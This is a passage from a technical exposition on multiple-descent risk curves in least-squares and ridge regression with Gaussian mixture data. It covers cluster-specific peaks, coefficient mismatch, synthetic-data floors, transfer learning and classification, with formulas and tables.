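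The simulations agree with the conjecture. The main one uses 150 examples, 50 from each of three clusters. Each covariance has eigenvalue 1 in half the directions and 0.1 in the other half, and the second and third clusters are rotated by 15° and 30° relative to the first. The risk has one peak, at p = 150. In two further experiments with 200 examples, one cluster has uncorrelated features and the other has pairs of features with correlations of up to 0.87. The risk again has only the classical peak.

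For Gaussian inputs, the distances dᵢ settle much of the question without the Dyson equation. Let a and b be the smallest and largest eigenvalues found in any cluster covariance. When p exceeds n, the part of xᵢ perpendicular to the other inputs is a Gaussian vector in p − n + 1 dimensions, and its variance in each direction is between a and b. The average of 1/dᵢ² is therefore between 1/b and 1/a times its value for isotropic inputs. Weighting by the second-moment matrix, whose eigenvalues also lie between a and b, gives

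(a/b) σ² n/(p − n − 1) ≤ V ≤ (b/a) σ² n/(p − n − 1)

for p ≥ n + 2, where V is averaged over training sets.

When p is below n, the same argument works on the columns of X. Given all the other columns, the entries of column j are independent Gaussian numbers with variance at least a. Their means may differ from zero, but, as with the cluster centres, such a shift can only lower the average of 1/dⱼ². Hence

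V ≤ (b/a) σ² p/(n − p − 1)

for p ≤ n − 2. A ridge penalty only reduces the variance, so both upper bounds also hold with a penalty. Neither argument uses shared eigenvectors. The average variance is thus bounded at every fixed ratio other than γ = 1, and without a penalty it diverges as γ falls towards 1. The bounds don't give the limiting value of the variance or show that a single training set comes close to it, which a proof based on the fixed-point equations would do.

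The factor b/a also shows how large an increase the bounds allow. It is 10 in the experiment with rotated clusters and 19 in the scale mixture, where the actual increase is at most a factor of 5.26. In one of Bigot and colleagues' profiles with an additional hump, the variances are 1 and 0.0005, so b/a is 2,000. The variance can then become very large well away from p = n, and a plot of the risk can show a second peak there even though the limiting variance doesn't diverge.

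## When a mixture has more than one peak

The bounds that place the peak at p = n depend on b/a, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance in any cluster. If a cluster has no variance in some direction, a is zero and the bounds are vacuous. Clusters can then have their own thresholds, and the risk can peak more than once, on either side of p = n.

### Two clusters with separate features

Suppose 700 of 1,000 training examples come from a cluster with variance 1 in the first half of the p features and variance 0 in the second half. The other 300 come from a cluster with the reverse pattern. The first cluster's inputs are zero in the second half of the features, so they carry no information about those coefficients. Least squares therefore splits into two separate regressions with p/2 features each, one on 700 examples and the other on 300. The test error of the first peaks at p = 1,400,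 and that of the second at p = 600.

The single-Gaussian formulas give the whole curve. The table uses r² = 5σ², spread evenly over the features, so each regression has a signal of 2.5σ². Test inputs come from the same mixture, so the last column weights the clusters by 0.7 and 0.3.

| Features (p) | Risk on the 700-example cluster | Risk on the 300-example cluster | Risk on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
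| 200 | 0.17σ² | 0.50σ² | 0.27σ² |
| 500 | 0.56σ² | 5.1σ² | 1.9σ² |
| 600 | 0.75σ² | infinite | infinite |
| 830 | 1.5σ² | 3.3σ² | 2.0σ² |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ² | 2.5σ² | 2.5σ² |
| 1,400 | infinite | 2.2σ² | infinite |
| 2,000 | 3.1σ² | 2.2σ² | 2.8σ² |

The mixture's excess risk has no peak at p = 1,000, where a single Gaussian with the same second-moment matrix has its only peak. At p = 600, the mixture's excess risk is infinite and that Gaussian's is 1.5σ², so Gaussian universality fails for this mixture.

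The first peak also comes long before the model fits all its training data. From p = 600, the fit reproduces the smaller cluster's 300 responses exactly, but it doesn't reproduce the other 700 until p = 1,400, the interpolation threshold.

The same argument gives up to K peaks for K clusters with no features in common. A peak occurs wherever the number of examples in a cluster equals the number of features in which the cluster varies. If a single cluster varies in only half of the p features, its peak moves to p = 2n.

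### Matching examples to features

Most clusters share some features, and then the regression doesn't split. In this case, Huang and colleagues find the peaks by pairing examples with features and counting the pairs. They use a graph with one node per training example and one per feature, where each example is connected to its active features, meaning those with positive variance in the example's cluster. A matching is a set of these connections in which no node appears twice. A maximum matching has as many connections as possible, and with probability 1 that number is the rank of X.

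A feature may be matched in one maximum matching and unmatched in another. Huang and colleagues prove that, as the ridge penalty vanishes, the fit misses part of a feature's coefficient, causing bias, exactly when at least one maximum matching leaves that feature out.

Whether the variance diverges depends on the data left after deleting the features that carry bias and every example for which any of them is active. The variance stays finite if every group of g remaining features is active for at least g + 1 of the remaining examples. It diverges if some group of g remaining features is active for exactly g of those examples, because the group then forms a square block of data, like an ordinary regression at p = n.

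Both results follow from the Dyson equation by adding up its terms. Write Γᵢⱼ for the variance of feature j in the cluster of example i, and fⱼ for the limit of λtⱼ as λ goes to zero, which is the share of coefficient j that the fit misses. For the features that carry bias, the equation becomes

1 = fⱼ + Σᵢ Γᵢⱼfⱼ/(Σₗ Γᵢₗfₗ).

For each example i, the fractions sum to 1 over these features, so it supplies one unit of information, divided among its active features. fⱼ is the share that feature j still lacks. For all these missing shares to be positive, any set of examples must have more of these features active than there are examples in the set.

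For the remaining features, tⱼ has a finite limit only if

1 = Σᵢ (Γᵢⱼtⱼ/n)/(1 + qᵢ)

has a finite solution, where the sum covers the remaining examples and qᵢ is the sum of Γᵢⱼtⱼ/n over the remaining features. Adding this up over a group of g features gives g on the left. On the right, each example contributes less than 1, because its numerator is at most qᵢ and its denominator is 1 + qᵢ. So g has to be smaller than the number of examples for which the group is active. If the two numbers are equal, no finite tⱼ solve the equations.

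In the mixture with clusters of 700 and 300 examples, the second half of the features first forms a square block at p = 600. Between p = 600 and p = 1,400, those features carry bias. Deleting them and the smaller cluster leaves p/2 features and 700 examples, which form a square block at p = 1,400. Above p = 1,400, every feature carries bias and nothing remains that could diverge.

For irregular patterns, a computer can do the counting with a procedure based on Dulmage and Mendelsohn's 1958 decomposition of such graphs. The procedure takes linear time once a maximum matching is known, and is available in MATLAB, Python and R.

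### Clusters that share some features

Huang and colleagues work out the case of two clusters with n/2 examples each. Let a features be active only in the first cluster, b only in the second and c in both, with a at least as large as b, and let all three numbers grow in proportion to p. Their conditions then reduce to a simple rule. If a is larger than b + c, there are two peaks, at

a = n/2 and b + c = n/2.

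Otherwise there is one peak, at a + b + c = n.

Take n = 1,000, split equally between two clusters, with 45% of the features active only in the first cluster, 10% only in the second, 10% in both and 35% in neither. At p = 1,111, the features active only in the first cluster number 500, as many as its examples, and the variance diverges. At larger p, the coefficients of these features can fit any response in the first cluster, whatever the shared coefficients are. The first cluster's examples then no longer constrain the shared coefficients, so the second cluster's 500 examples have to determine those as well as the coefficients of its own features. Together these make up 20% of the coefficients, and they number 500 at p = 2,500, where the variance peaks again. The fit always misses the coefficients of features active in neither cluster, but this adds no test error because those features don't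 vary in the test inputs either.

In their simulation, Huang and colleagues keep the 45% and 10% shares fixed and vary the share b that is private to the second cluster. The clusters' active directions are hidden in the data by a rotation, so no single measured feature needs to be zero in either cluster. The rule predicts these peaks:

| Share private to the second cluster | Predicted peaks (γ) |
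|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 and 2.50 |
| 25% | 1.11 and 1.43 |
| 35% | 1.11 |
| 45% | 1.00 |

The simulated risk has two peaks that move toward each other and merge as predicted. When the researchers replaced the Gaussian numbers with draws from a heavy-tailed Student distribution, whose third moment is infinite, the curves were almost identical. In simulations with three clusters, the number of peaks grew as the clusters' thresholds moved apart.

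Correlated examples can produce more than one peak even without clusters. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues turned each of 100 examples into five copies by randomly shuffling the features within small blocks, and gave every copy a response with fresh noise. Shuffling doesn't change the average of a block, so the 500 copies contain only 100 distinct values of each block average, but differences between features within a block are uncorrelated across copies. The theorem doesn't strictly apply because the copies aren't jointly Gaussian. If they were, the counting rule would put the peaks at 200 and 800 features for blocks of two, and at 300 and 600 for blocks of three. The test error did have additional peaks for both block sizes.

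The theorem also requires the clusters to share their eigenvectors, which excludes, for example, two clusters in subspaces at an oblique angle to each other. Any two examples must be linked by a short chain of examples with enough active features in common. If the data fall into unconnected pieces, such as one of 700 examples and one of 300, the theorem applies to each piece separately.

The penalty is a more serious restriction. It must go to zero more slowly than n^(−1/12), which is still about 0.3 for a million examples, so the proof is far from covering the tiny penalties used in the simulations. The proof also leaves out a penalty of exactly zero, but when clusters have no features in common, the single-Gaussian formulas cover that case because they apply to each cluster. Finally, Huang and colleagues' proof that the variance diverges covers only the case where n and p grow by repeating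 one fixed pattern of clusters and features. They expect the variance to diverge for any sequence of datasets that approaches a square block, but proving it would require controlling how sensitive the equations are near that point.

### Peaks below p = n

A peak below p = n doesn't require two clusters of comparable complexity. Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, study a mixture whose second cluster is a line. A share π₁ of the inputs comes from an isotropic Gaussian. The rest have the form αz, where z is a fixed vector and α is a standard Gaussian number. With the isotropic inputs scaled to unit variance, the limiting excess risk is

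R = σ² π₁γ/(π₁ − γ) for γ < π₁,

R = σ² π₁²/(γ − π₁) + π₁ r²(1 − a²)(1 − π₁/γ) for γ > π₁,

where a is now the cosine of the angle between β and z. The only peak is at γ = π₁. With 1,000 examples, 700 of them isotropic, the risk diverges near p = 700. At p = 1,000 it is just 1.63σ² plus a bias of at most 0.21r².

Counting coefficients explains the peak's location. The 300 examples on the line determine only the coefficient along z. Only the 700 isotropic examples constrain the other p − 1 directions, so the square block appears at p = 701. The theorem of Huang and colleagues doesn't cover a cluster this thin, since two examples on the line share only one active feature, but the count still gives the right location. Li and Sonthalia prove their formula for β perpendicular to z. In simulations with 600 features, it was also accurate for β parallel to z.

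These data have no interpolation threshold, because the 300 responses on the line are noisy multiples of one unknown number, and no linear model can reproduce them all, however many features it has. The training error is lowest at γ = π₁ but is still above zero there. The peak therefore marks the point where one part of the data has as many samples as features. In ordinary regression, the model also first fits the training data perfectly at that point.

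Full-rank data can't behave like this when one adds features to an unpenalised fit. *Multiple Descent* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that below p = n the average excess risk never falls as features are added, whatever their distribution. There is no bias below the threshold in this setting, because the columns of X are linearly independent and each model contains the whole signal. Leaving out the last feature is then the same as forcing its coefficient to zero, which can only reduce the noise in the predictions. The theorem doesn't apply to either mixture above because their columns become linearly dependent before p = n.

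Li and Sonthalia also give an example with full-rank data, but it includes a ridge penalty. Each input is the sum of a signal along one fixed direction and isotropic noise, and the response depends only on the signal. Two Gaussian clusters with opposite centres and labels of +1 and −1 are a special case. For λ = μ²γ, which keeps the total penalty constant when p is fixed and n varies, the risk has a local maximum at

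γ = 1/(1 + μ²),

or γ = 0.5 for μ = 1. They trace this to the way the penalty changes the alignment between the responses and the singular vectors of the data. The peak depends on which size varies. With n fixed and p growing, the simulated risk peaked for μ = 0.1 but not for 0.2 or 0.5, even though the length of the fitted coefficient vector still peaked at larger μ.

### Small variances instead of zeros

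Measured features rarely have exactly zero variance. Bigot and colleagues plot triple descent, a risk curve with two peaks, even for a variance profile without zeros. In a quarter of the examples, the first quarter of the features have variance 0.0005 and the rest have variance 1. In the other examples, the two variances are swapped. There are 100 training examples, and p runs from 10 to 600.

If the small variances were zero, the clusters would have separate features. The smaller cluster would have n/4 examples for 3p/4 features, so its threshold would be at γ = 1/3. The larger cluster would have 3n/4 examples for p/4 features, so its threshold would be at γ = 3. Since no variance is zero, the limiting variance of the fit diverges only at γ = 1, but it can get very large in between.

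Take γ between 1/3 and 1, and consider the features in which the larger cluster barely varies. The smaller cluster has too few examples to determine all their coefficients, so the rest of the information has to come from inputs with a standard deviation of 0.022. Solving the Dyson equation at λ = 0 for small variances gives these features

tⱼ ≈ (1 − 1/(3γ))/(0.0005(1 − γ)),

which is about 1,300 at γ = 0.5. The other features have tⱼ ≈ 1/(1 − γ) = 2. For test inputs from the mixture, the variance of the fit is then about

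125σ² (3γ − 1)/(1 − γ) for 1/3 < γ < 1,

125σ² (3 − γ)/(γ − 1) for 1 < γ < 3.

These approximations break down near γ = 1/3 and γ = 3, where the leading terms vanish. At both γ = 0.5 and γ = 2 they give a variance of 125σ², compared with σ² for a single isotropic Gaussian.

This curve has only one peak. It rises from γ = 1/3, diverges at γ = 1, and then falls until γ = 3, with high shoulders on both sides. The theorem of Chen and colleagues rules out a peak below p = n, because the columns of X are linearly independent there when every variance is positive. A second peak can occur above p = n, depending on the test inputs, which the formulas of Bigot and colleagues allow to have different variances from the training inputs. The table compares two choices of test inputs.

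| γ | Variance if 0.0005 were 0, tested on the mixture | Variance with 0.0005, tested on the mixture | Variance with 0.0005, tested on the larger cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.82σ² | 0.80σ² | 0.09σ² |
| 1/3 | infinite | 6.8σ² | 0.14σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.65σ² | 126σ² | 0.50σ² |
| 1 | 0.50σ² | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 1.6σ² | 126σ² | 2.7σ² |
| 3 | infinite | 13σ² | 13σ² |
| 4 | 2.3σ² | 2.2σ² | 2.9σ² |

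Inputs from the larger cluster hardly vary in the directions with the worst coefficient errors, so those errors have little effect on predictions for these inputs. The shoulders therefore disappear from the last column, and the curve shows triple descent. The error diverges at γ = 1 and has a finite peak of about 13σ² at γ = 3, where the larger cluster has as many strong features as examples. The condition on test inputs that Schaeffer and colleagues identified for one Gaussian also matters for mixtures, and here it determines how many peaks the curve has.

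Bigot and colleagues relate the extra peaks to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Σ̂. For this profile, it stays close to zero from γ ≈ 0.25 to γ ≈ 3, whereas for isotropic data it is close to zero only near γ = 1. This is consistent with the calculation, in which Σ̂ has n(3γ − 1)/4 small eigenvalues for γ between 1/3 and 1, n(3 − γ)/4 for γ between 1 and 3, and none outside that range. At γ = 0.5, there are about n/8 of them, with a typical size of 0.00025.

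The variance can be finite even when the smallest eigenvalue looks like zero on a plot. The height of the shoulders is inversely proportional to the mixture's small variance. Raising the small variance from 0.0005 to 0.005 lowers the variance at γ = 0.5 from about 125σ² to about 12σ², and adding more examples and features at the same γ leaves it there. At γ = 1, however, the limiting variance is infinite for any positive value of the small variance.

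Whether a small variance acts like zero also depends on the penalty, because the Dyson equation adds λ to the information about each feature. With λ = 0.01, twenty times the small variance, the variance of the fit at γ = 0.5 drops from 126σ² to below σ², close to its value for exact zeros. Huang and colleagues observe the transition in simulations that replace the zeros with small variances. The peaks are softer at moderate variances, and the curves approach those for exact zeros as the variances shrink. They have no theory for variances that shrink as n grows. Such a theory would have to track how the small variances compare with the penalty.

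More irregular profiles can have even more peaks. Bigot and colleagues also plot triple descent for a profile with three clusters and quadruple descent for one in which the variance of feature j in example i is

|(i − j)/min(n, p)|⁶ + τ,

with a small positive τ. In effect, every example is its own cluster and barely varies in the features whose position is close to its own. The smallest eigenvalue is again near zero over a wide range of γ. Nobody has derived the location of these peaks, and Bigot and colleagues point out that it would require bounds on the solutions of the Dyson equation that are not available for arbitrary profiles.

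### Choosing the shape of the curve

So far the clusters were given and the peaks followed. Chen and colleagues go the other way and choose the distribution of each new feature so as to obtain a desired curve. The number of examples is fixed, the features are independent of one another, and every new feature has one of two distributions. One is the standard Gaussian. The other is a mixture of three narrow Gaussians with equal weights,

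⅓N(0, s²) + ⅓N(−μ, s²) + ⅓N(μ, s²).

Above p = n, adding a standard Gaussian feature can lower the average risk, and adding a mixture feature with suitable μ and s can raise it. Choosing between the two at each step can produce any number of peaks, placed anywhere except right at the interpolation threshold. Below p = n, adding a feature can't lower the risk, but a mixture feature can raise it by any amount.

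This is consistent with the earlier result that cluster centres can't move the peak, because that result assumed the number of clusters is small compared with n. Here each mixture feature has its own three centres, so p such features produce 3^p clusters, and almost every training example is in a cluster by itself.

The size of the jumps below p = n comes from an extremely rare event. With probability 3^(−n), all n training values of the new feature fall in the narrow component around zero. The fit then divides the noise by numbers of order s, while two thirds of test inputs have a value near ±μ for that feature. For μ = 1, this event alone raises the average risk by roughly

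σ² · 3^(−n) · (2/3)/(s²(n − p − 2)),

where p is the number of features before the addition. The expression goes to infinity as s goes to zero. With 20 training examples, though, the event happens once in about 3.5 billion training sets, so the jump would almost never appear in an experiment.

The result is best read as a proof that linear regression itself imposes no particular shape on the curve above p = n. Chen and colleagues note that complicated curves rarely occur in practice outside carefully built examples, and conclude that the familiar shapes must come from properties shared by typical data and from the inductive bias of the fitting method. The rank-deficient clusters of Huang and colleagues are a less artificial source of extra peaks, because the peaks need only two groups of examples and don't depend on rare training sets. Data pooled from a rich source and a much simpler one,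 such as the real and synthetic gene-expression measurements mentioned earlier, come close to that structure.

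## Clusters with different regression coefficients

So far, every cluster has had the same β. If the clusters have different coefficients and one model is fitted to the pooled data, the test error still peaks at p = n, but the differences between the coefficients contribute to the peak just as noise in the responses does. The test error therefore diverges there even without noise in the responses.

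### Disagreement as extra noise

Let two equally likely clusters share the input distribution N(0, I) and have coefficients β + δ and β − δ. If tᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the cluster of example i, the responses are

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + tᵢxᵢᵀδ + εᵢ.

The sign tᵢ is independent of xᵢ and has mean zero, so the best single linear predictor has coefficients β. A model without the cluster labels cannot predict the middle term, which leaves a residual with variance ‖δ‖².

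Let gᵢ be the change in β̂ when the i-th response rises by 1, which is the i-th column of the pseudoinverse of X.

1. Label noise shifts β̂ by the sum of the εᵢgᵢ, with average squared length σ² Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖². This is the usual variance.
2. Disagreement shifts β̂ by the sum of the tᵢ(xᵢᵀδ)gᵢ. The signs are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and leave Σᵢ (xᵢᵀδ)²‖gᵢ‖².
3. Rotating the feature space changes neither the distribution of X nor the lengths of the gᵢ. The expected sum is therefore the same for every direction of δ, and averaging over directions replaces (xᵢᵀδ)² by ‖δ‖²‖xᵢ‖²/p.
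4. For large p, ‖xᵢ‖²/p is close to 1 for every example, which leaves ‖δ‖² Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖².

The disagreement therefore adds ‖δ‖² to σ² in the variance, on both sides of the threshold. A new example follows β + δ or β − δ while the fit aims at β, which costs another ‖δ‖² however good the fit is. With r² = ‖β‖² for the shared part of the signal, the limiting excess risk is

R = ‖δ‖² + (σ² + ‖δ‖²) γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

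R = ‖δ‖² + r²(1 − 1/γ) + (σ² + ‖δ‖²)/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

This is the earlier formula for features left out of the model, which here are the p products tᵢxᵢⱼ. An analyst who knows the clusters can add these products, which amounts to fitting each cluster separately.

Take 1,000 examples with no label noise, ‖β‖² = 1 and ‖δ‖² = 0.25:

| Features (p) | Pooled fit, same rule in both clusters (δ = 0) | Pooled fit, rules β ± δ | Separate fits, rules β ± δ |
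|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 900 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0 | infinite | 0.63 |
| 1,100 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.19 |

Only the pooled fit to clusters with different coefficients has a peak in its risk. Past the peak, its risk has a minimum only if r² exceeds σ² + ‖δ‖², and here that minimum is 1.0, at p = 2,000. Separate fits have much lower risk below the threshold. At p = 10,000 the pooled fit has slightly lower risk, because the part of the signal that the clusters share then matters more than the difference between them.

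The same derivation covers any number of clusters with any weights. The extra noise is then the weighted average of the squared distances between each cluster's coefficients and their overall mean.

Unlike ordinary noise, disagreement between the clusters' coefficients varies in size with the input. Vardhan, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025) point out in *Learning and Generalization with Mixture Data* that standard regression theorems don't apply for this reason. When n is much larger than p, disagreement contributes (p + 2)/p times as much variance as independent noise of the same size, which is three times as much for one feature and 2% more for 100.

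Vardhan and colleagues prove that, with several linear rules and isotropic Gaussian inputs, the excess over the best single rule is at most of order (σ² + Δ²)p/n, up to a factor that depends on the confidence level. Here Δ is the largest distance between any two rules. This bound agrees with the exact formula for small γ. The theorem requires n to exceed a multiple of p log p, so it does not cover the region near the interpolation peak.

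### A small share of wrong data

Often only one cluster matters, and the other is a cheaper substitute. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study real data mixed with synthetic data whose coefficients are slightly wrong. Let the synthetic share be π₂, the real share π₁ = 1 − π₂, and the squared distance between the two coefficient vectors c². For isotropic inputs and p below n, the excess risk on real data is

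R = π₂²c² + (σ² + π₁π₂c²) γ/(1 − γ).

The pooled fit estimates the weighted average of the two coefficient vectors, which is π₂c away from the vector for real data. "Model collapse" is the loss of quality in models trained on the output of other models. In its "strong" form, the error has a floor of π₂²c² that remains however large the dataset gets.

Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even 1% of synthetic data can produce it. That is true in the limit, but the floor is then only 0.0001c². If c² = σ², the ordinary variance σ²p/n stays above that floor until there are 10,000 examples per feature. With 20% synthetic data, the floor is 0.04c², and the variance falls to it at 25 examples per feature.

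Their general theorem gives the ridge risk at any ratio of p to n, on both sides of the peak, for clusters that share a covariance and whose regression coefficients differ by a random vector. When they instead fit m random combinations of the features, the bias, the variance and the mismatch error all diverge at m = n. Their corollary for isotropic inputs with p > n omits a factor of 1/(γ − 1) from one term, so it contradicts the theorem it comes from.

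The floor comes from fitting one rule to mixed samples. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (September 2026) proves that, when the share of synthetic data is fixed, the floor also appears under stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients using a few examples at a time. Training in two stages instead of on mixed samples removes the floor.

### When pooling helps

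Statisticians call the cluster of interest the target and the other the source. The target has n₂ examples and coefficients β₂, the source has n₁ examples and coefficients β₁, and c² is again ‖β₁ − β₂‖². Adding source data reduces the variance if the pooled sample size is far from the peak, but it also pulls the fit towards β₁.

If the target alone has more examples than features, the answer depends on how c² compares with the excess risk of least squares on the target data, E = σ²p/(n₂ − p). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, prove three cases for clusters with randomly drawn differences between their rules:

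- c² up to E: any amount of source data helps.
- c² between E and E + σ²: source data help up to a certain amount and hurt beyond it.
- c² of at least E + σ²: any amount hurts.

Their estimator also gives each dataset its own scale factor, but the formula for the plain pooled fit leads to the same three cases. In their simulation, with p = 100, n₂ = 300 and σ² = 0.25, E is 0.125. For c² = 0.18, the risk from the pooled formula is lowest, at 0.102, with about 200 source examples, and pooling starts to hurt at about 840. Since n₂ exceeds p, the pooled sample size is always past the peak.

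On the other side of the peak, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, derive the risk of the minimum-norm fit to both datasets when p exceeds n = n₁ + n₂. For isotropic inputs it is

R = σ² n/(p − n) + ‖β₂‖²(1 − n/p) + c² n₁(p − n₁)/(p(p − n)).

The last term is the cost of the shifted coefficients, and it diverges at n = p just as the noise term does. Averaging the formula over two clusters of equal size, each taking its turn as the target, gives the extra-noise rule exactly. From it they obtain the condition under which pooling beats the target data alone:

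‖β₂‖² > σ² p²/((p − n)(p − n₂)) + c²(p − n₁)/(p − n).

Both terms on the right grow without bound as n approaches p. Source data that bring the pooled sample size close to p therefore increase the error, even if they follow the same rule as the target data.

The next table uses p = 600 and n₂ = 100, the sizes in their simulations, with ‖β₂‖² = 5σ². Predicting zero gives an error of 5σ². Rows with n₁ > 500 use the formula for p < n.

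| Source examples (n₁) | Same rule (c² = 0) | c² = σ² | c² = 5σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4σ² | 4.4σ² | 4.4σ² |
| 200 | 3.5σ² | 3.9σ² | 5.7σ² |
| 300 | 3.7σ² | 4.4σ² | 7.4σ² |
| 400 | 5.8σ² | 7.2σ² | 12.5σ² |
| 500 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 700 | 3.0σ² | 4.1σ² | 8.5σ² |
| 1,100 | 1.0σ² | 1.9σ² | 5.6σ² |
| 5,900 | 0.1σ² | 1.1σ² | 5.0σ² |

When c² = σ², a little source data reduces the error slightly, a moderate amount increases it greatly, and a very large amount cuts it to about a quarter of its starting value. Stopping at 400 source examples would wrongly suggest that the source data is useless. When c² = 5σ², source data never helps.

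The theorem assumes that p/n stays a fixed distance above 1, so it covers the approach to the peak but not the peak itself. Its error bound shrinks only like p^(−1/12), which is 0.59 for 600 features. The simulations follow the formulas much more closely than this bound suggests, on both sides of the peak. Song and colleagues prove the result for any shared covariance with eigenvalues between two positive bounds, and extend it from Gaussian inputs to linear transformations of independent random variables with all moments bounded. When the eigenvalues are unequal, the directions of β₂ and the shift matter as well as their lengths.

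### Shifted covariance

Song and colleagues also treat the case in which source and target share β but differ in covariance, again with p > n and covariances that have common eigenvectors. A mismatched source can then be better than a matched one. In their example, the target covariance is the identity, and the source has variance κ > 1 in half the features and 1/κ in the other half. As κ grows, the risk falls if n₁ is below p/2 and rises if n₁ is above p/2.

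The limit of very large κ explains the switch. The source inputs then vary enormously in p/2 features, and the fit divides the noise in the source responses by large singular values, so that noise disappears. With p = 600, n₂ = 100 and n₁ = 200, the variance falls from σ² to 0.33σ². This works for at most p/2 = 300 source examples. Any further examples have to determine coefficients of features in which the source barely varies, and the fit greatly amplifies their noise. The switch therefore happens when the number of source examples equals the number of features in which the source varies strongly, which is also where the extra peaks appeared for clusters with separate features.

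### How fast the error falls as data grow

The results above fix the ratio of p to n. Research on scaling laws instead studies how quickly the error falls as the dataset grows, typically with infinitely many features, eigenvalues that decay as a power of their rank, and a ridge penalty tuned at every dataset size. This work does not cover the interpolation peak, but it shows how much differences between the clusters' coefficients raise the error when the dataset is large.

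*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies regression on data labeled partly by one linear rule and partly by another, without label noise. As the number of samples n grows, the error on the majority rule first falls like n^(−ν), where ν depends on the eigenvalues and coefficients, then like n^(−ν/(ν+1)), and finally stops improving except by a constant factor. For ν = 0.34, an estimate for language models, the exponents are 0.34, 0.25 and 0. Ordinary label noise would also produce the slower middle rate. Here the only noise is the disagreement between the two rules, which starts to matter once the dataset is large enough for the fit to pick it up.

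If the clusters share the same regression coefficients, there is no floor, and mixing can speed up learning. In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare training on n target examples, on n^g auxiliary examples, and on both together. The target eigenvalues decay like k^(−a₁) and the auxiliary ones like k^(−a₂). They prove that the combination has a better exponent than either dataset alone if and only if a₁ − a₂ exceeds 1 and g lies between a critical value and 1. Auxiliary data with a slower decay vary more in directions where the target inputs hardly vary, so they help estimate coefficients that the target data barely constrain.

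In one simulated setting (a₁ = 3.2, a₂ = 1.2), the critical value is about 0.55. With g = 0.75, ten times as much target data divides the error by about 5.9 for the target alone, 5.6 for the auxiliary data alone and 7.5 for the mixture. Tuned ridge regression achieves the best possible exponent whenever mixing improves it. The ridge formula behind this result requires the covariances to share their eigenvectors, but it also matched simulations on image features that did not satisfy the technical assumptions.

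Wu and colleagues then trained language models with 81.5 million parameters on text from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, plus text from six other sources. The mixture improved the scaling when the auxiliary text grew with exponent 1.25, but made no noticeable improvement at 0.75 or 1.75. The regression theory allows improvement only for exponents below 1, so the experiment supports the prediction that a favourable range exists, but not the predicted location of that range.

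## When the label is the cluster

When the response is the cluster label, the task is classification, such as telling two types of tumour apart by gene activity. Least squares leaves residuals here even if every label is correct, as it also does when clusters have different coefficients.

Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x = yμ + z, where z is standard Gaussian noise in p dimensions. As before, m = ‖μ‖ is the distance of each centre from zero, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

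### Least squares on cluster labels

The best linear predictor of y minimises E[(y − xᵀb)²]. Since E[xxᵀ] = I + μμᵀ and E[xy] = μ, it solves (I + μμᵀ)b = μ, which gives

b = μ/(1 + m²).

What this predictor leaves unexplained is

y − xᵀb = (y − μᵀz)/(1 + m²), with variance 1/(1 + m²).

For m = 2, its predictions for the positive cluster average 0.8 and have a standard deviation of 0.4, while the label is always 1. No linear function can be constant within each cluster and still differ between them.

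This leftover acts on the fit like label noise. Since X = yμᵀ + Z, the rotation argument for cluster means applies to y as well, so replacing the n signs by n standard Gaussian numbers changes nothing in the proportional limit. The inputs and responses are then jointly Gaussian, and the leftover is independent of the inputs. So this is the familiar single-Gaussian regression with Σ = I + μμᵀ, β = μ/(1 + m²) and σ² = 1/(1 + m²). Below the threshold its excess risk is

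R = γ/((1 − γ)(1 + m²)),

which diverges at p = n although no label is wrong. Moving the clusters apart reduces the noise but never removes it.

In classification only the sign of the prediction counts. For a new input, yxᵀβ̂ is Gaussian with mean μᵀβ̂ and standard deviation ‖β̂‖. The share of wrong signs is therefore Q(am), where a is the cosine of the angle between β̂ and μ, and Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds t. Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, derive the limit of this error on both sides of the threshold. Their formulas simplify to

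error = Q(m²√(1 − γ)/√(m² + γ)) for γ < 1,

error = Q(m²√(1 − 1/γ)/√(m² + γ)) for γ > 1.

At γ = 1 the error is 1/2 for every m, which is no better than guessing. Without the factors √(1 − γ) and √(1 − 1/γ), the expression is the lowest error any method can reach when the direction of μ is not known in advance. The factors account for the extra error from using least squares.

Past the peak, the error is lowest at γ = 1 + √(1 + m²), where it equals Q(√(1 + m²) − 1). With 1,000 features and m = 2, this minimum is 10.8%, at 309 examples. As the number of examples grows, the error climbs to 50% at 1,000 and doesn't return to 10.8% until about 1,773.

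### The separability threshold

Classifiers more often use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−t)), or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t), where t = yxᵀb is the score of an example. Both losses are small when t is large and positive. The squared loss, (1 − t)², penalises a confidently correct score of 3 as much as an incorrect score of −1.

For this reason the training losses reach zero at different model sizes. Least squares has to solve n equations, which takes p = n. The logistic and hinge losses only require b to satisfy n inequalities, yᵢxᵢᵀb > 0. If some b does, the data are linearly separable, and scaling that b up drives the logistic loss towards zero and makes the hinge loss exactly zero.

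If m = 0, the labels are coin flips unrelated to the inputs. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the probability of separability is then the chance of getting fewer than p heads in n − 1 fair tosses. With 1,000 examples, this probability is 0.08% at p = 450 and 99.9% at p = 550. In the limit, the threshold is sharp at γ = 1/2.

A signal makes separation easier. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, compute the threshold with the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which swaps the question for an easier one:

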